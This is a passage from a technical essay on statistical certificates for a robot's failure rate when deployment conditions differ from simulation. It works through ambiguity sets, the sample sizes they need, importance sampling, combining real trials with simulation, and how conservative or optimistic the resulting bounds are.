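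The new method picks states so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them. For each picked state and each command, it runs the simulator many times and averages the next state. It then fits a function that bounds the differences between these averages and the model's predictions from above. To this function it adds an allowance for the error in the averages and another, equal to a Lipschitz constant times ε, for the states in between.

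This gap bounds the difference in the *average* next state, so individual steps can still go outside it. The proof also uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error of the averages at one state and command at a time, so a tester who wanted to be confident about all of them at once would have to divide β among them. Even without that division, if the allowance is a tenth of the standard deviation of the next state, Chebyshev's inequality requires 10,000 simulator runs at each state and command for 99% confidence.

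That many runs is feasible in software but not on a physical robot. The paper compares a mathematical model with Gazebo, a detailed simulator that it assumes is close to reality. The radius of a deployment certificate has to cover the gap between Gazebo and a hospital, but that gap has not been measured.

### The radius at which the certificate breaks

A tester who cannot justify a radius can turn the calculation round. Instead of choosing a radius and reporting the failure bound, the tester fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and reports the largest radius at which the certificate still meets it. This *break-even radius* comes from the same formulas. For total variation, it is the acceptable rate minus the nominal one. For KL, it is the divergence between two coins:

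0.05 · log(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.99) = 0.041,

for a nominal bound of 1% and a limit of 5%.

The next table gives the break-even radius for each set. It also shows how common wet floors could become before a building left the set, assuming they occur in 0.1% of simulated runs and nothing else changes. The Wasserstein row uses the robot that fails only when friction drops from 0.50 to 0.20.

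| Set | Break-even radius | Wet floors allowed | Radius that includes the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.040 | 4.1% | 0.099 |
| Contamination | 0.040 | 4.1% | 0.099 |
| KL | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.37 |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | 1.4% | 9.8 |
| Density ratio | cap of 5 | 0.5% | cap of 100 |
| Wasserstein | 0.012 | 4.1% | 0.030 |

The hospital lies outside every set, so none of these certificates supports using the robot there. The third column expresses the radius in terms a buyer can check, such as whether the floors are wet in more than 4% of runs.

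The break-even radius keeps the 95% confidence of the original test, because the only uncertain input is the 1% bound. For the same reason, the tester can publish the whole curve of failure bounds against radii without dividing β among the radii. The calculation must use the 1% bound rather than the observed failure rate, because an observed rate of zero would make the KL break-even radius infinite.

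More simulation raises the break-even radius, but the size of the increase depends on the type of set. After 2,995 clean runs, the nominal bound is 0.1%. The total variation radius then rises only from 0.040 to 0.049, while the KL radius rises from 0.041 to 0.15 and the cap on the density ratio rises from 5 to 50. The KL and density-ratio increases both depend on the assumption that every environment in the building can also occur in the simulator.

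The break-even radius is the distance to the nearest distribution that could break the limit. Many distributions further away are harmless, so a building outside the radius is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a hospital with unfamiliar wallpaper might be at the maximum total variation distance from the simulator without causing any extra failures.

A buyer also can't check wet floors alone, because every difference between the simulator and the hospital counts towards the same radius. If 2% of the hospital's runs involve glass doors that the simulator lacks, the total variation set covers wet floors in at most 2.1% of the remaining runs, instead of 4.1%.

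## How many simulated runs and real trials are needed

A robust certificate requires more clean runs than an ordinary one, because the nominal failure probability must be low enough to stay acceptable when the distribution shifts. Suppose the hospital accepts a failure rate of up to 5%. The tester can find the number of runs needed for any of the reweighting sets in two steps.

1. Find p*, the highest nominal failure probability at which the worst case is still 5%.
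2. Find the number of clean runs that bounds the nominal failure probability at p*. This is log β / log(1 − p*), rounded up.

For total variation with a radius of 0.02, p* is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and log 0.05 / log 0.97 = 98.4, so the tester needs 99 runs. For chi-square with the same radius, p* solves (0.05 − p)² = 0.02 · p(1 − p). The smaller root is 0.0271, which gives 110 runs. For KL, p* solves

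0.05 · log(0.05/p) + 0.95 · log(0.95/(1 − p)) = 0.02.

Repeated halving gives p* = 0.0178, which requires 167 runs. The table also shows results for some other sets and for a 1% limit, all at 95% confidence.

| Set | p* for a 5% limit | Clean runs, 5% limit | Clean runs, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5% | 59 | 299 |
| Total variation, 0.02 | 3% | 99 | impossible |
| Chi-square, 0.02 | 2.7% | 110 | 1,115 |
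| KL, 0.02 | 1.8% | 167 | about 5,700 |
| Density ratio, cap of 10 | 0.5% | 598 | 2,995 |
| KL, 0.2 | 0.035% | about 8,600 | about 390 billion |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 0 | impossible | impossible |

A total variation radius of 0.05 adds 5 percentage points to the bound, so even a million clean runs would give a bound of 5.0003%, just above the 5% limit. In the KL rows, every radius has a p* above zero, but a tenfold increase in the radius multiplies the number of runs needed at the 5% limit by about 50. A KL ball just large enough to include the hospital with the wet floors would require about 240,000 runs.

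The robot also has to be much better than p* to have a good chance of completing every run without a failure. A robot that fails 1% of the time completes 99 runs without a failure only 37% of the time, and 167 runs only 19% of the time. Under total variation, a tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 157 runs instead of 99, and the same robot then passes 53% of the time.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, call p* the perturbed risk level and prove that the two steps preserve the original confidence. They also compare different kinds of ball by finding the smallest of each kind that contains the same 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For a 1% limit, the density-ratio cap was 2.05 and p* was 0.49%, which takes about 610 clean runs. With chi-square,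 p* was 0.03%, which takes about 10,000 runs. For KL, total variation and the related Hellinger distance, p* was zero to four decimal places.

The comparison makes the density-ratio cap look better than it is. To keep the ratio finite, Heinlein and colleagues had to centre that set on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than any of the 25. The centres of the other balls had standard deviations between about 1.5 and 1.75. Because the test runs must come from the centre, the policy would face more extreme conditions in the cap's 610 runs than in the runs for the other balls, and would probably fail more often.

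### Two routes to a finite-sample bound

The counts in the table do not depend on how many quantities describe an environment, because the tester only has to estimate how often one fixed policy fails. By contrast, the sample sizes that *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives for learning a robust policy grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task.

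The other way to get a bound is to put a ball around the distribution of sampled environments and make it large enough to contain the true distribution. This takes far more runs in the friction example, where L = 0.15, r = 0.5 and the allowed shift is 0.01. Bounding the nominal risk first leaves 3% for nominal failures and 2% for shift, so 99 runs with margins above 7.5 cm are enough for a 5% certificate. With a ball around the sample, the total radius can be at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which leaves 0.015 for sampling error. If friction is the only quantity and lies between 0 and 1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees an error within that limit after about 8,200 runs. With three such quantities, the N^(−1/d) rate and Fournier's constants raise the number to about 16 million.

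With the larger sample, a designer can use the same environments to compare any number of policies, because whether the ball contains the true distribution doesn't depend on the policy. A tester with one finished policy doesn't need to make these comparisons.

A bound on the nominal risk plus a shift penalty is valid only if the runs are independent draws from P₀, the policy is fixed before they begin, and the limit on the shift comes from evidence outside the simulation. A Wasserstein penalty also requires a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin. The shape of P₀ can be unknown.

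### When the same runs also chose the policy

A tester who uses the test runs to pick the best of several policies has to divide β among them, as with repeated tests. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 100 policies, an ordinary 5% bound requires 149 runs, up from 59 for a single policy.

A designer who tunes continuous parameters has no such list. Heinlein and colleagues use the scenario approach, which finds the best design that satisfies the specification in every sampled environment. If the problem is convex and has d parameters, at most d samples determine the solution, and the bound is the same as if d − 1 runs had failed. With ten parameters, an ordinary 5% bound takes 311 samples. A total variation radius of 0.02 raises this to about 520.

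One test of the robust version used a simple controller for a moving mass. The controller used 1,000 sampled disturbances spread evenly over a square, but the deployment disturbances came only from the square's corners, where they were four times as dense as in the sampling distribution. Over 800 repetitions, the predicted failure rates were slightly higher than the observed ones. The density-ratio cap of 4 was just large enough to cover this shift, so the test shows that the bound can be close to the observed failure rate when the tester knows the right cap.

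A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters or more, and its training problem isn't convex. For such a policy, we can apply the sampling part of Herceg and Antunes's PAC-Bayes theorem to pass/fail results, whose σ is at most ½. With 299 failure-free training runs, a KL divergence of 10 from the prior and 95% confidence, the bound on the average failure probability is 18%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 124,000 runs. Running the finished policy in 299 fresh environments without a failure also gives a 1% bound, so reusing the training runs makes sense only when fresh ones are very hard to obtain.

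### Drawing the ball around margins

A tester can also avoid the dimension problem by drawing the ball around the distribution of margins instead of the distribution of environments, but this makes the shift harder to interpret. A facilities manager can say whether the floors are wetter than in the simulator, but has no way to judge whether deployment lowers the robot's margins by more than 3 cm. The tester needs either paired runs or a Lipschitz constant to relate a shift in the environment to a change in the margins.

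The distribution of margins is also specific to one policy. After a policy update, wet floors that used to lower the margin by 3 cm may lower it by 6 cm, so the old radius no longer applies. But a ball around this distribution can cover changes that the environment description leaves out, such as a pedestrian who reacts differently, as long as their effect on the margin stays within the radius.

Certifying the sampling part of that radius requires a known lower limit on the density of the margins. Long and colleagues instead tuned the radius on simple distributions, aiming for a 10% limit at 95% confidence. A radius of 1/√N was large enough for scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, but scores from a standard normal distribution needed 4/√N. A tester who doesn't know the distribution can't tell which radius to use. The exact binomial method doesn't require choosing a radius, and on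 the uniform scores it gave the tightest threshold once it had the minimum of 29 samples.

### Searching near failures and sampling them more often

The exact Wasserstein bound requires searching for the failure nearest to each sampled environment, which takes further runs. This search can take a lot of computation even without a robot simulator. Villuendas and colleagues give the example of choosing a spanning tree in a network with 50 nodes and 350 connections. With 100 sampled scenarios and only ten random neighbours of each, their method would have to generate about 122 million numbers at every step, so they work with small batches instead. For the delivery robot, trying ten neighbours of each of 299 environments would take 2,990 extra simulated runs, with no guarantee of finding the nearest failure.

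Very low values of p* raise a separate difficulty, because they take so many runs. Importance sampling, which *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes, reduces the number by drawing environments from another distribution G, in which failures are more common, and correcting for the change:

estimated failure probability = average of (1 if the run fails, 0 if it passes) × (density under P₀ / density under G).

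Suppose the robot fails on every wet floor and on no others, and 0.1% of simulated runs have wet floors. Estimating its failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 ordinary runs. If half the runs drawn from G have wet floors, each failure gets a weight of 0.002 and 100 runs are enough. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) uses importance sampling to speed up tests of automated vehicles.

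These savings depend on knowing where the failures are. According to *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), G must at least be able to generate every failing environment that P₀ can. In practice, G must also generate them often enough to appear in the test. Suppose the robot also fails on thick carpet, which appears in 1% of runs under P₀ but only one in 100,000 runs under G. A test of 1,000 runs from G has a 99% chance of including no carpet, in which case it will report a failure probability near 0.1% instead of 1.1%.

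Importance sampling also cannot reduce the number of clean runs needed when the tester knows nothing about where failures lie. If no weight exceeds w, the failure probability under P₀ is at most w times the failure probability under G. The weights average 1 over draws from G, so w is at least 1. A bound that assumes nothing about where failures lie is therefore at least as high as the bound from the same number of clean runs drawn directly from P₀.

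For reweighting sets, the worst case depends only on p, so the tester can use importance sampling to estimate p without knowing the worst-case distribution. For a Wasserstein ball, the tester must also estimate how much probability lies near failure. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, solve this problem for one class of models and an order-2 ball of radius θ. They choose a cut-off distance u so that the average over P₀ of the squared distance to failure, counting environments farther than u as zero, equals θ². Their method uses the same samples to find u and then to estimate the worst-case failure probability.

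In a two-dimensional example with a worst-case probability of three in a million, ten million ordinary samples gave a relative error of about 20%, and the new method reduced it to 0.04%. The new method's variance was about 220,000 times smaller, which made it about 25,000 times as efficient after accounting for its longer running time.

The method requires a normal nominal distribution and a convex set of failures. The tester must also know the failure closest to the centre of the distribution and the distance from every sample to the failure set. A tester with a portfolio model may know all of this. For a robot that can skid, stall or clip a trolley, the failures are unlikely to form a convex set, and the tester would have to search for the closest failure, which they were trying to avoid.

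### Real trials that measure the shift

A real trial can help estimate the shift or test the policy directly. Measuring a whole distribution takes many observations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) uses the distance between samples from a source and a target distribution to calculate the confidence that the target lies within a given distance of the source sample. This confidence depends on both sample sizes, so unlimited simulation does not make up for a small real sample. Even for friction alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, measuring the Wasserstein distance to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 readings from the hospital, according to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

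Mapping the simulator's errors state by state, as in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, also requires many tests. For a robot described by two position coordinates and a heading, halving the spacing between tested states multiplies their number by eight. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) also cites the time and cost of collecting real data.

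Measuring one important frequency takes far less effort. The robot's 5% total variation certificate covers wet floors in up to 4.1% of runs if nothing else changes. If someone checks the hospital's floors at 72 randomly chosen times and places and finds them all dry, wet floors make up at most 4.1% of the conditions there, with 95% confidence. Together with the simulated test, this gives a 5% certificate at 90% confidence. Each check takes seconds, needs no robot and remains useful after the policy changes.

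### Combining real trials with simulated copies

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct a simulator's estimate of a policy's average performance. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. The tester draws real environments at random, builds a simulated copy of each, and runs the policy in all the copies. A random subset also gets a real trial. The estimate is

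average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

The second term removes the simulator's average bias. A confidence interval for finite samples then accounts for the random variation in both terms.

The tests used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and had to generalise to other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot policy fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations and at least 700 additional simulated ones, with a confidence level of 90%.

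| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, simulation narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that with hardware alone would have taken roughly 80 evaluations. Each evaluation averaged five physical attempts, so that would have meant about 400 attempts instead of 300.

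The savings disappeared for the best-performing policy, which is the case closest to certification. When nearly every real trial succeeds, the real scores vary very little, and an imperfect simulator adds more variation than it removes. For a robot that fails in 1% of real runs and 1% of simulated runs, subtracting the simulated results reduces the variance only if more than half of the failures happen in the same environments in both, which is much harder to achieve than matching the overall failure rate.

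Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, study a version that estimates from the data how much weight to give the predictions. It is guaranteed to improve on real data alone only when the sample is large, although earlier work claimed that it always does. If the data are normally distributed and predictions are unlimited, it improves on real data alone only when the correlation between predictions and real measurements exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real measurements. This threshold is 0.13 for 60 trials and 0.35 for ten. Splitting the real data, so that each half sets the weight for the other, raises the thresholds to 0.19 and 0.58. Without splitting, the intervals can be too narrow. On protein data with 20 real labels and a correlation of 0.81, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

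SureSim always gives the simulator full weight, so it needs a higher correlation. With unlimited simulation and equally variable real and simulated scores, the correlation between the scores must exceed 0.5 for SureSim to reduce the variance. Testers should therefore check the correlation on a few pairs before building thousands of simulated environments. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of paired estimate for precise manipulation tasks.

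The guarantee assumes that all the environments, with and without real trials, are independent draws from the deployment distribution. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. Badithela and colleagues instead took the extra simulated objects from a separate library and filtered out those unlike anything in the real set. In the test with four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. That difference alone lowers the estimate of real performance by almost five percentage points. Even with perfect sampling, the interval applies only to the distribution the environments were drawn from and does not account for later changes in it.

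### When direct testing is cheaper

Bounding the hospital's failure rate at 5% with 59 failure-free real trials requires no simulator, radius or Lipschitz constant. The trials only have to come from the deployment distribution. At five minutes each, including resetting the robot, they take about five hours. For one policy in one building, this is almost certainly less work than justifying an ambiguity set. When the plausible total variation shift is larger than the failure limit, real trials are the only one of the two options that works.

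Direct testing becomes less practical as the limit falls, since a 0.1% bound would take 2,995 real trials, or about 250 hours. It also becomes too time-consuming if the team updates the policy every week, and it may be unacceptable if a failed trial could injure someone. A robust certificate then has an advantage, because the team can reuse an ambiguity set for the environments across many policies and needs only new simulated runs for each one.

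Real trials can also support a robust certificate. If 99 clean trials come from the hospital as it is today, the total variation row of the table gives a 5% bound that still holds after a later shift of up to 0.02, for example if wet floors become two percentage points more common in winter. This takes 40 more trials than a 5% bound that doesn't allow for a shift.

The same idea works for several buildings. Suppose a company has ten hospitals and chooses one at random for each trial. Any condition is at most ten times as common in one hospital as in the pooled distribution, so a density-ratio cap of ten covers all of them. After 598 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most 5% in every hospital at once, with 95% confidence. Testing each hospital separately and dividing β among them would take 104 trials per hospital, or 1,040 in total.

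## How conservative the certificates are

A certificate is conservative to the extent that its bound exceeds the failure probability in deployment. The excess can come from a loose statistical bound, a loose worst-case calculation, or an ambiguity set that has too large a radius or includes implausible distributions. More simulation reduces only the excess from the statistical bound.

Suppose the delivery robot has a margin of 9 cm on dry floors, where friction is 0.50, and fails on wet floors, where friction is 0.20. The simulator makes the floor wet in 0.1% of runs. In the building where the robot is used, the floor is wet in 0.6% of runs, and dry floors have a friction of 0.4988, which is harmlessly different from the simulator's 0.50. The robot therefore fails in 0.6% of runs there.

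The tester knows none of this and has only 299 runs with margins above 8 cm, a valid Lipschitz constant of 0.4, and a Wasserstein radius of 0.006. With a margin of 8 cm, the nearest failure is at least 0.08/0.4 = 0.20 away, so the certificate is 1% + 0.006/0.20 = 4%. The next table replaces the tester's figures with the true ones, one at a time.

| Replacement | Bound | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
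| None | 4.0% | |
| Nominal failure probability of 0.1% instead of 1% | 3.1% | More simulated runs |
| Distance to failure of 0.30 instead of 0.20 | 2.1% | Better analysis of the policy |
| Simulator and building 0.0027 apart instead of 0.006 | 1.0% | Measurements in the building |
| The building's own distribution instead of the worst one at that distance | 0.6% | Knowing which conditions change |

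Unlimited simulation would lower this certificate only to 3.1%. The last row arises because part of the building's distance from the simulator comes from a harmless loss of grip on dry floors, while all of the worst distribution's distance comes from wet floors.

Earlier examples had larger excesses. Padding in a loose calculation accounted for most of the extra width of the imprecise networks' intervals. An adversary that could choose a new worst case at every step turned a 0.1% allowance into a 45% failure probability.

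### Rare events that a Wasserstein ball exaggerates

A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability can move and how far, but it does not account for how rare an environment was originally. In the example, a radius of 0.006 lets wet floors rise from 0.1% of runs to 2.1%, a 21-fold increase. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) identifies this as a general problem. Making a rare extreme event many times more likely may require moving very little probability, so the ball allows it even when the relative increase is implausible.

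The paper's remedy is to add a KL term, which penalises large relative changes, to the Wasserstein distance. If the tester also required a KL divergence of at most 0.02, wet floors could rise only to about 1.2%. However, around a finite sample, the KL term excludes unseen environments, just as a KL ball does, and including them was the main reason for using a Wasserstein ball.

### Loose inequalities and shifted traffic

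Long and colleagues measured how conservative different statistical methods are, using 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A simple model predicted that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading, and the score was the distance between its predicted and actual positions six seconds later. Each method used 1,000 trajectories to compute the radius of a circle meant to contain at least 90% of future positions, with 90% confidence. Long and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 random draws of the data.

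With no shift, ordinary conformal prediction gave an average radius of 24.0 m, but the circle reached 90% coverage in only 55% of draws. The exact binomial method gave 24.8 m and reached 90% coverage in 89% of draws, about as intended. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser, reached it in every draw, but its 26.8 m radius was 8% larger than the exact method's. This excess shrinks with more data. For normally distributed scores, the Hoeffding threshold was 21% too high with 1,000 samples and 6% too high with 10,000.

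Long and colleagues then computed the radius from vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles. In the next table, an allowance of "8 m" means every error may grow by up to 8 m. An allowance of "5 m and 5%" means every error may grow by up to 5 m and, in addition, 5% of errors may change in any way.

| Method | Allowance for shift | Radius | Average coverage | Draws reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
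| Ordinary conformal | none | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| Conformal | 8 m | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Robust optimisation | 8 m | 31.5 m | 92.3% | 99.1% |
| Conformal, marginal guarantee | 5 m and 5% | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Conformal | 5 m and 5% | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |
| Robust optimisation | 5 m and 5% | 33.1 m | 94.1% | 99.9% |

For turning vehicles, 90% of errors were below 29.7 m, so the shift-aware methods exceeded the necessary radius by 0.5 to 7.0 m. The 36.7 m circle is the largest because its method uses a higher rank among the sorted errors, where the data are sparse and the next error may be much larger. Robust optimisation instead adds a fixed number of metres.

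The 8 m allowance was too small. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 m to 29.7 m, so the allowance should have been at least 9.5 m. Coverage held only because Hoeffding's inequality added about 2.8 m, more than sampling error required. The exact binomial method added only 0.8 m in the test without shift. With that correction, the radius would have been about 29 m, and coverage would probably have fallen below the target. Tightening one part of a certificate can therefore make it fail if another part is too small.

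A shift can also be large with little effect on the score. When Long and colleagues used data from Boston to predict errors in Singapore, the 90% level moved only from 23.9 m to 23.7 m, because the errors depend on how vehicles move and not on the city. An allowance for every visible difference between the two cities would have been almost entirely unnecessary.

Fixed allowances work less well for scores with an upper limit. In an image-classification test with slight motion blur, robust optimisation pushed the threshold past the highest possible score in 34% of draws, so the method listed all 1,000 labels as possible answers. The delivery robot's margin can't exceed 10 cm, so an allowance of 10 cm or more would leave nothing to certify.

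Even with exact statistics, a system whose true error rate is below the limit often fails to get a certificate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act on a model's answer only when the answer looks reliable. It calculates how many examples such a system needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. When fifty groups of users must be certified at once, a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 450 examples per group, and one with a true error rate of 9% needs 13,407.

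### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

Certifying a finished policy doesn't change how it behaves, but a policy designed for the worst case may do worse in ordinary conditions. Researchers can calculate this drop in performance for linear systems with quadratic costs.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) compares a controller designed for the nominal noise with one designed for the worst noise in a Wasserstein or KL ball. The comparison used ten random problems, each with two state variables and two time steps, and radii from 0 to 10. As the radius grew, the robust controller's advantage in the worst case became very large, while its cost under nominal noise stayed almost as low as the nominal controller's.

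The form of the worst case helps explain why the robust controller lost so little performance. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the adversary increases the variance of the noise and leaves its mean at zero. If all the variances grow by the same factor, the best controller doesn't change, because it depends only on the size of the disturbances relative to the measurement errors. Every noise source in the experiment had the same radius, so the adversary may have increased the variances in similar proportions. The systems were also stable on their own. Without any control, the state would have shrunk by more than 80% at each step. The loss could be larger for a system that is hard to stabilise or has very uneven uncertainty.

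Martin and Belgioioso prove an upper limit on the price. They compare the robust controller with an ideal one designed for the true distribution of disturbances, and show that

true cost of robust controller ≤ true cost of ideal controller × (1 + 2ρ(2b + ρ)/a).

Here ρ is the radius of an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the sample, b is the largest standard deviation of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and a is the smallest true variance in any direction. If a and b are both 1, the robust controller's cost is at most 4% higher at a radius of 0.01, 42% higher at 0.1 and 600% higher at 1. This bound grows in proportion to the radius when the radius is small, and to its square when the radius is large.

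The theorem covers linear controllers and disturbances with zero mean and nonzero variance in every direction. Extreme disturbances must be rarer than under a normal distribution, and the radius must be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. Meeting the last condition takes a lot of data. With 14 uncertain quantities, halving the permitted conservatism requires about 16,000 times as many samples.

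Martin and Belgioioso tested the limit on a system with 14 uncertain quantities, using between 50 and 50,000 samples. The test violated two of the theorem's conditions: the disturbances were normally distributed, and the samples were far too few to guarantee that the ball contained the true distribution. The limit still often held and captured how the cost grew with the ball's radius.

With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius lowered the true cost because it kept the controller from overfitting the sample. With more samples, any increase in the radius raised the cost. At large radii, the cost was about the same for every sample size.

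### Certificates that are too low

A certificate can also be too optimistic, which is the more dangerous error, when the deployment distribution lies outside the ambiguity set. Even a small distance from the simulator doesn't rule out much larger losses in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, while the loss that one run in N exceeds is arbitrarily worse under one of them.

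The construction starts with the distribution of losses in testing and moves 2/N of the probability to a copy of that distribution in which every loss is larger by M. Half of the copy lies above the original median plus M, so the probability that a run's loss exceeds that level is at least 1/N. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 2M/N, the probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. If the original losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is also at most 2M/N.

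With N = 1,000,000 and M = 1,000, both distances are at most 0.002, but the loss that one run in a million exceeds rises from 13.8 to more than 1,000.

This construction changes only two runs in a million, so it doesn't invalidate a correct bound on the failure probability. The worst-case formula already allows for such changes. At a KL radius of 0.002, it raises a nominal failure probability of one in a million to 0.04%. The result matters when some failures are much worse than others. A hospital may tolerate a robot that occasionally brushes against people but not one that knocks them down, and a bound on how often the robot touches people doesn't distinguish between these failures.

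Rare kinds of input can cause the same trouble without any shift. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a method that forecasts a model's worst result in deployment by extending a line through its highest risk scores in testing. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored eleven language models by the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Someone testing a robot could make the same mistake by extrapolating from its margins on dry floors to wet floors.

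Test data cannot always show that a KL radius is too small. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) proves that, in general, no finite sample is enough to reliably estimate KL or Rényi divergences, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine their values. Narrower comparisons, such as how often the floor is wet, don't have this problem.

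A KL set that is adequate at the start can become too optimistic as the agent learns during operation. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) explains that as an agent becomes more confident, its nominal model may stop giving any probability to a rare catastrophe. A KL ball around that model then excludes the catastrophe at every radius, while a Wasserstein ball can still include it.

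### The form of the shift

Whether a guarantee still holds also depends on which part of the distribution changes. Priye and colleagues tested this with a system that sorts users' requests by intent and declines to answer when it is unsure. The target was for at least 90% of its answers to be correct.

One test raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%. With the old settings, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored the guarantee and raised accuracy to 93.5%, but it made the system considerably less useful, as only 45.5% of requests were then answered.

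In another test, the correct answers to some requests changed but the mix of requests did not, so reweighting could not help. When 5% of outcomes changed, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. When 10% changed, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

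The robot faces both kinds of shift. A reweighting set can cover a wetter building, but it can cover pedestrians who step aside less often only if the description of the environment includes their reactions. If the description omits them, the distance between the simulator and the building may be zero even when the failure rate rises tenfold.

### Ways to tighten a certificate

The most effective remedy is to let only named factors shift. Suppose an improved robot completes 299 runs on dry floors and 59 on wet ones without a failure. It then fails at most 1% of the time on dry floors and 5% on wet ones, each with 95% confidence. In a hospital where up to 10% of floors are wet, its failure probability is at most

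0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.4%,

with a combined confidence of 90%. A total variation ball large enough to include the same hospital gives 10.9%, because it lets every kind of failure become more common. The lower figure assumes that conditions on dry floors and on wet floors otherwise stay as they were in the simulator. If the hospital also has glass doors, the 1.4% no longer applies.

Physical limits are a safer way to exclude distributions than assumptions about their shape. A robot can't touch someone who is out of reach, and excluding that possibility cut an earlier step-by-step bound from 45% to 2%. No physical law requires a robot's margins to have a single peak, and assuming they do produced a bound of 4.4% for a robot that failed 10% of the time.

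Tighter sensitivity bounds can make certificates less conservative, as long as they are still true upper bounds. *TRACE* (2026), a method for explaining how a model's errors change when its inputs shift, replaces the global Lipschitz constant with a quantile of the slopes measured on held-out examples. The quantile is a more realistic estimate, but some slopes may exceed it. In the example that opened this section, suppose the measured slopes suggested a constant of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The nearest failure would then appear to be 0.40 away instead of its true 0.30, so the tester would add 1.5% for the shift, although the worst distribution in the ball adds 2%.

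Reporting the bound at several radii shows how much it depends on the choice of radius, though it doesn't make the certificates less conservative. For a nominal bound of 1%, the certificates are as follows.

| Radius | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 8.1% |

A buyer who needs a failure rate of at most 5% has to decide between KL radii of 0.01 and 0.1, but one who can accept 10% doesn't. The curve is more useful if the tester marks where known buildings fall on it, because otherwise the buyer can't tell which radius is relevant.

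### Is the worst case over an arbitrary ball informative?

Even an exact calculation gives the worst case only over a set that somebody chose, so a sceptic can object that the result describes the choice more than the robot. The objection is strongest for reweighting sets, whose worst-case formulas depend on the policy only through its nominal failure probability. Certifying over a KL ball, for example, is in effect the same as requiring a lower failure rate in the simulator. Suppose two robots each fail in 1% of simulated runs, one only on wet floors and the other through dozens of unrelated coincidences. A KL radius of 0.02 gives both a certificate of 3.6%, although the first would do far worse in a wet building.

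The usual reply is that using a single simulator is also an arbitrary choice, equivalent to setting the radius to zero. That radius is almost certainly wrong, and the error can be large. In the driving experiment, a circle meant to cover 90% of positions covered 66.9%.

The reply shows that the ordinary 1% isn't a neutral starting point, but it doesn't justify any particular ball. For the hospital at a total variation distance of 0.099, a radius of 0.02 is also too small, and it may be more misleading than zero because the certificate appears to account for the shift. A stricter pass mark can still be sensible, as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate of the hospital's failure rate.

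The certified number is informative when someone can check whether the deployment distribution belongs to the set. A facilities manager can do this for a limit on wet floors but not for a KL radius. Long and colleagues note that every method they compared for handling distribution shift needs the size of the shift as an input. They consider it an open problem to estimate that size from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee.
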